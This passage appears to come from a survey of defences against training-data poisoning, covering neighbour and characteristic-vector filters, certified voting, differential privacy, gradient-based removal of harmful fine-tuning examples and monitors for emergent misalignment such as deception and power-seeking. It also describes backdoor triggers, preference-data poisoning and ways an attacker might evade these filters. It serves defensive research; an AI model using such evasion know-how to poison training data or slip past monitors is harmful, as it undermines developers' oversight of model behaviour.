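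Peri and colleagues also tried networks trained to withstand small pixel changes. These networks resisted 98.6% of the polytope attacks without any filtering, but their accuracy was 85% instead of 94%. Engstrom and colleagues could not match features on this kind of network without visibly changing the picture.

The neighbour vote works only if enough clean examples surround the poison. Aghakhani and colleagues found that poison images usually pass the filter when they outnumber the training images of the target's true class. Peri and colleagues suggest duplicating images in small classes until all classes are the same size, but this can't help if the target's class is missing from the training data. Aghakhani and colleagues tested that case by using flowers as targets for a classifier with no flower class. With k at 50, the filter stopped every attack on ordinary targets, but bullseye still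 succeeded 66% of the time on the flowers. Stopping bullseye completely required k above 150, which removed more than 70 images, 45 of them clean. Labelled examples placed in an empty region between two classes would presumably be hard to filter for the same reason.

### Comparing every layer

De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, tested the neighbour filter against much more poison, up to 14% of a 500-image training set. That is about 70 poison images, more than the 50 images each class started with. Aghakhani and colleagues expected the filter to fail under these conditions.

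Their own filter uses more than the last layer. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using their mean and variance. For each image, the filter combines the means and variances from every such layer into a characteristic vector. It computes a similar vector for each class, then removes any image whose vector is closer to that of another class than to that of its own class. The reasoning is that an effective poison image has to resemble the target's class at several depths of the network, however the attacker made it.

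| Filter | Feature collision | Bullseye | Gradient matching | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 8% | 66% | 48% | 87% to 89% |
| Spectral signatures | 3% | 55% | 66% | 65% to 85% |
| Characteristic vectors | 3% | 4% | 4% | 90% |

*Attack success rates from De Gaspari and colleagues with 14% poison and frozen features, averaged over four network designs. They counted only attacks that had succeeded without a defence. Accuracy with clean data was 90%. Spectral signatures is an older filter that looks for a direction in feature space along which poison examples stand out.*

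EPIC, another defence, removes training examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest. It stopped every attack on the one network design tested, but reduced accuracy from 89% to 74% or lower.

The characteristic-vector filter needs a trained network, so it doesn't yet work for training from scratch. The main experiments include no attack designed to evade it, and an attacker who knew about the filter could try to match the expected means and variances as well. Any poison images in a class count towards that class's vector, so a large batch of them might also shift the vector towards the target, much as attackers shifted the average used by the anomaly detectors.

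A developer can also search for poison after a model has made a suspicious mistake. In *PIFC-CLD*, Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues (2026) take all the training images with the label that the model wrongly gave the target, divide them into two clusters, and compare each cluster's distance to the target. They report that, for a bullseye attack, 99% of the images they flagged were poison and they found 95% of the poison. However, the paper contradicts itself about whether the nearer or the further cluster is poisoned, so these figures need confirmation. The method helps only if someone notices the mistake.

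### Certifying a prediction by vote

All these filters assume that poison looks unusual in some particular way. Another approach limits how much any example can do, whatever it looks like. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this with the kind of vote described earlier, among models trained on separate parts of the data. A fixed formula, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, assigns each image to one part. The assignment depends only on that image, so a new poison image can affect only one model.

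Suppose 50 models vote on a picture of an airplane, and 34 choose "airplane", 13 choose "frog" and three choose other labels. At worst, one poison example turns an "airplane" vote into a "frog" vote, which narrows the lead from 21 votes to 19. After ten poison examples, the count is at worst 24 to 23 and the prediction is still "airplane", but an eleventh could change it to "frog".

In general, a prediction is safe from any

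⌊(lead − t) / 2⌋

added examples, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. For a lead of 21, this gives 10 either way. Altering an existing image counts as removing one example and adding another, which may affect two models, so the same lead is guaranteed to survive only five altered images.

This guarantee holds for clean-label attacks and for attacks nobody has invented yet, even if the attacker knows everything about the models. The defence reduces accuracy, because each model learns from only a fraction of the data.

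| Number of models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Poison examples that half of test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23% | 45% | – |

*Results from Levine and Feizi on CIFAR-10. An image counts only if the vote also classifies it correctly, so the last row has no value.*

Nine examples are 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set, while the gradient-matching attacks typically used 500. An accuracy of 70% is also poor for this dataset and well below FixMatch's. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) raised the certified share of CIFAR-10 images by up to 3.87% without losing further accuracy, which is useful but leaves both problems largely in place.

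The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then learn features from the whole set of images, and only the labels have to be split among them. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the predictions for half of the test images could withstand 392 changed labels. But this version assumes the attacker hasn't changed the images, so it gives no guarantee against clean-label poisoning.

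Two recent papers also concern wrong labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses the models' internals to calculate how much label poisoning a vote can withstand. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* applies voting to data whose examples are linked. On one dataset, splitting the labels among 100 models cut accuracy to just over 20%. On several others, also training the models on guessed labels generally restored accuracy to 70–80%.

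### Voting on larger problems

In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) tested voting on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. A single network chose the right class out of 1,000 for 52.5% of pictures. A vote among three models was right for 35.9%, and a vote among sixteen for 18.3%. Even if all sixteen agree, their answer is guaranteed to stay the same only against at most eight poison examples among 1.28 million.

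Accuracy fell less on easier tasks. The right class was among the single network's top 100 guesses 97% of the time, compared with 93% for three models and 83% for sixteen. This fits the lethal dose conjecture, which implies that a learner can tolerate more poison when it needs fewer examples to learn the task. Voting may therefore work better for coarse decisions, such as whether an image is acceptable, than for fine ones, such as identifying a dog's breed.

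Wang and Feizi used smaller networks for the vote, so training all sixteen took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single network, but making predictions took up to eight times as long.

In practice, voting can stop attacks far larger than the guarantee covers. Wang and Feizi gave 1,281 pictures a one-pixel trigger and a wrong label. This backdoor worked 67% of the time on the single network and 0.35% on the sixteen voting models. But when the trigger was a black square 16 pixels wide, the backdoor worked 99% of the time on both. Each of the sixteen models saw only about 80 of the poisoned pictures, which was apparently too few to learn a faint trigger but enough to learn an obvious one.

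Models can also vote when generating text, choosing each token by majority. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that manipulated 10% of a small language model's preference data to inject a chosen subject into its answers. When the subject was Donald Trump, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.49% of the time against a vote of twenty. These rates were measured against one known attack, which was much larger than the paper's guarantee covers. The defence also requires running twenty models to produce each token.

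### Differential privacy and outlier removal

*Differential privacy* limits the influence of each example without splitting the data. The training procedure caps how far any one example can move the weights, then adds random noise. In the simplest version, adding m examples can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(mε), where a smaller ε means more noise. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a model trained on clean data would have a 1% chance of mislabelling the target. Ten poison examples could raise that chance to at most 2.7%. For fifty examples the limit is over 100%, so the guarantee gives no useful protection. Reducing ε extends the guarantee to more examples, but the extra noise usually lowers accuracy.

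Other guarantees apply to learners that discard outliers before training. They bound how much an attack can lower average accuracy, assuming the clean training data resembles the test data. Levine and Feizi point out that such results don't cover any particular input. This is a serious gap here because an attack that targets one picture, such as Shafahi and colleagues', barely changes the average.

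### Tracing harm to training examples

A language model's training answers usually have no class labels, so a developer can't compare each example's label with its neighbours' labels. Researchers have instead tried to estimate how training on each example would change the model.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compute a compressed gradient for each training example and compare it with the gradients of known unsafe answers. Training on a high-scoring example would push the model in roughly the same direction as training on the unsafe answers. Earlier work by He and colleagues used a similar ranking to find harmless examples that weaken refusal, but on much smaller datasets. The newer method uses only the network's last four layer blocks, and it processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors.

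One test of the scores used models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. It compared gradients to check whether the insecure code was more similar to the models' harmful answers than matching secure code was. For a Mistral model, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. For a Qwen model the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

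They then removed the highest-scoring 20% of Tulu 3, a popular public collection of training conversations, and trained three small models on the rest. To measure safety, they added an optimised string of characters to harmful requests and counted unsafe answers.

| Training data | Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | Llama, 1 billion | Olmo, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% |
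| 20% removed at random | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% |
| 20% removed by a judging model | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| 20% removed by gradient score | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% |

*Share of harmful requests that the attack got the models to answer. Averages of three runs from Reddy and colleagues.*

The gradient filter clearly did better than a judge that read the text, but the models still answered at least 30% of the requests. The improvement was only 3 to 7 percentage points against a multi-turn attack that leads up to the harmful request through innocent questions.

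Removing more data didn't help. When Reddy and colleagues removed 40% of the data for the Llama model, its rate went back up to 39.0%, possibly because the filter also discards useful safety examples. When set to remove 20% of the data, the filter removed about 40% of the examples in two safety collections within Tulu 3, including a plain refusal of a request about illegal pornography.

### Forecasting from the dataset, and watching the model

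A developer might prefer a forecast for the whole dataset before training. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues trained 17 models on 32 datasets and recorded which of 16 failings, such as deception or flattery, became significantly more common. Their forecasting system uses a language model to rate how coherently and how broadly a dataset encourages bad behavior. A simple statistical model then combines those ratings with how often the failing usually emerges and how prone the model is to it before training.

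The forecasting system was tested on unseen datasets and unseen, stronger models. On a test set in which half of the cases showed a real increase, its forecasts were right 69.7% of the time. Leading language models asked directly for a forecast did little better than guessing. With an error rate of about 30%, the system's forecasts are not reliable enough to approve a dataset on their own, but they can help decide which datasets need closer inspection.

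Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose which examples to remove from 1,000 ordinary conversations. On multiple-choice questions, this filtering led to the least added misalignment, or tied for the least, on all four models they tried. In open conversations with GPT-4.1, added misalignment was 0.09 with this filtering and 0.13 without filtering, a difference that could be due to chance.

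*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that monitors the model during training instead. Carlini's second defence also did this, but it tracked predictions for individual pictures, while this one tracks seven directions in the model's activations, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, it runs the model on 115 neutral prompts and measures how far the model's average activations have moved along each direction. A statistical model converts the seven movements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers, and the monitor raises an alarm if that rate is above 6%.

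On three datasets not used to calibrate it, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and raised 5 false alarms on 251 safe ones. With seven random directions instead, the same procedure missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints. The choice of traits therefore matters, as one would expect if the trait directions are related to those Nadaf removed to prevent emergent misalignment.

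The monitor is less reliable when the training conditions change. It missed over a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints when training changed all the weights instead of a small added set. On a larger Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint, and still missed 16.4% after recalibration. It was also unreliable on a model that was misaligned from the start. It gave little advance warning. In 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the model crossed the misalignment threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Its main benefit is that it takes fewer resources than testing the model's behavior at every checkpoint.

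### Why judging examples one at a time can fail

Content filters and gradient-based methods usually score each example separately. If the scoring model is fixed, an example's score doesn't depend on the rest of the training set, but the example's effect can. In Clarke and colleagues' dilution study, for instance, the poison had almost no effect until it was mixed with clean data, so a score based on the poison alone could miss it.

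The convex polytope attack poses a similar problem, because a target can lie between several poison images without being close to any of them. With refusal, there may be no small group of bad examples to remove. Guo and colleagues weakened refusal even with the 100 ordinary examples that another group's method rated safest. Chen and colleagues suggest that their filter may have helped so little in open conversation partly because the forecasts describe the whole dataset, while the filter removes individual examples.

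Monitoring the model during training avoids this problem because the model has learned from the whole mixture. But neutral prompts won't contain an attacker's trigger, and Nghiem and colleagues did not test hidden backdoors. A developer therefore has reason to use both kinds of check, though neither is conclusive. In an October 2026 stress test, Anthropic found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

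### Controlling where data comes from

Developers can also make it harder to insert poison. Access controls limit who can add examples, change labels or submit comparisons for a reward model. *Provenance* records show where each example came from, when it arrived and who has changed it since. A developer can store a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that almost certainly changes if the file is altered. This reveals tampering after collection, but not poison already in the file when it arrived.

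Defenders who know where data came from can also limit each source's share of it. Kloft and Laskov calculated that capping each sender at 5% of the web traffic would have blocked all 20 of their exploits, if the attacker could not pose as several senders. A cap is much less useful against attacks that need only one image.

Voting can use the same records. If a developer puts all the data from one source into the same part, that source can change only one vote, however many examples it supplies. A lead of 21 votes would then survive any ten malicious sources. Wang and Feizi mention a related method that trains each model on data from a different period, which gives a guarantee against attacks that start too late or end too soon. Both methods still reduce accuracy and depend on correct records.

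Some attacks arrive through sources that look trustworthy. The attacker in Graf and colleagues' simulation posts comments on other people's web pages, so a record of the page's address would identify the page's owner rather than the attacker. Malware researchers need files from strangers, so they can't restrict submissions to people they know. An insider may have permission to change the data.

Provenance doesn't help when no adversary crafted the harmful data. Reddy and colleagues note that this was true of the examples they removed from Tulu 3, so even a perfect record of their origins would have given the developer no reason to exclude them.
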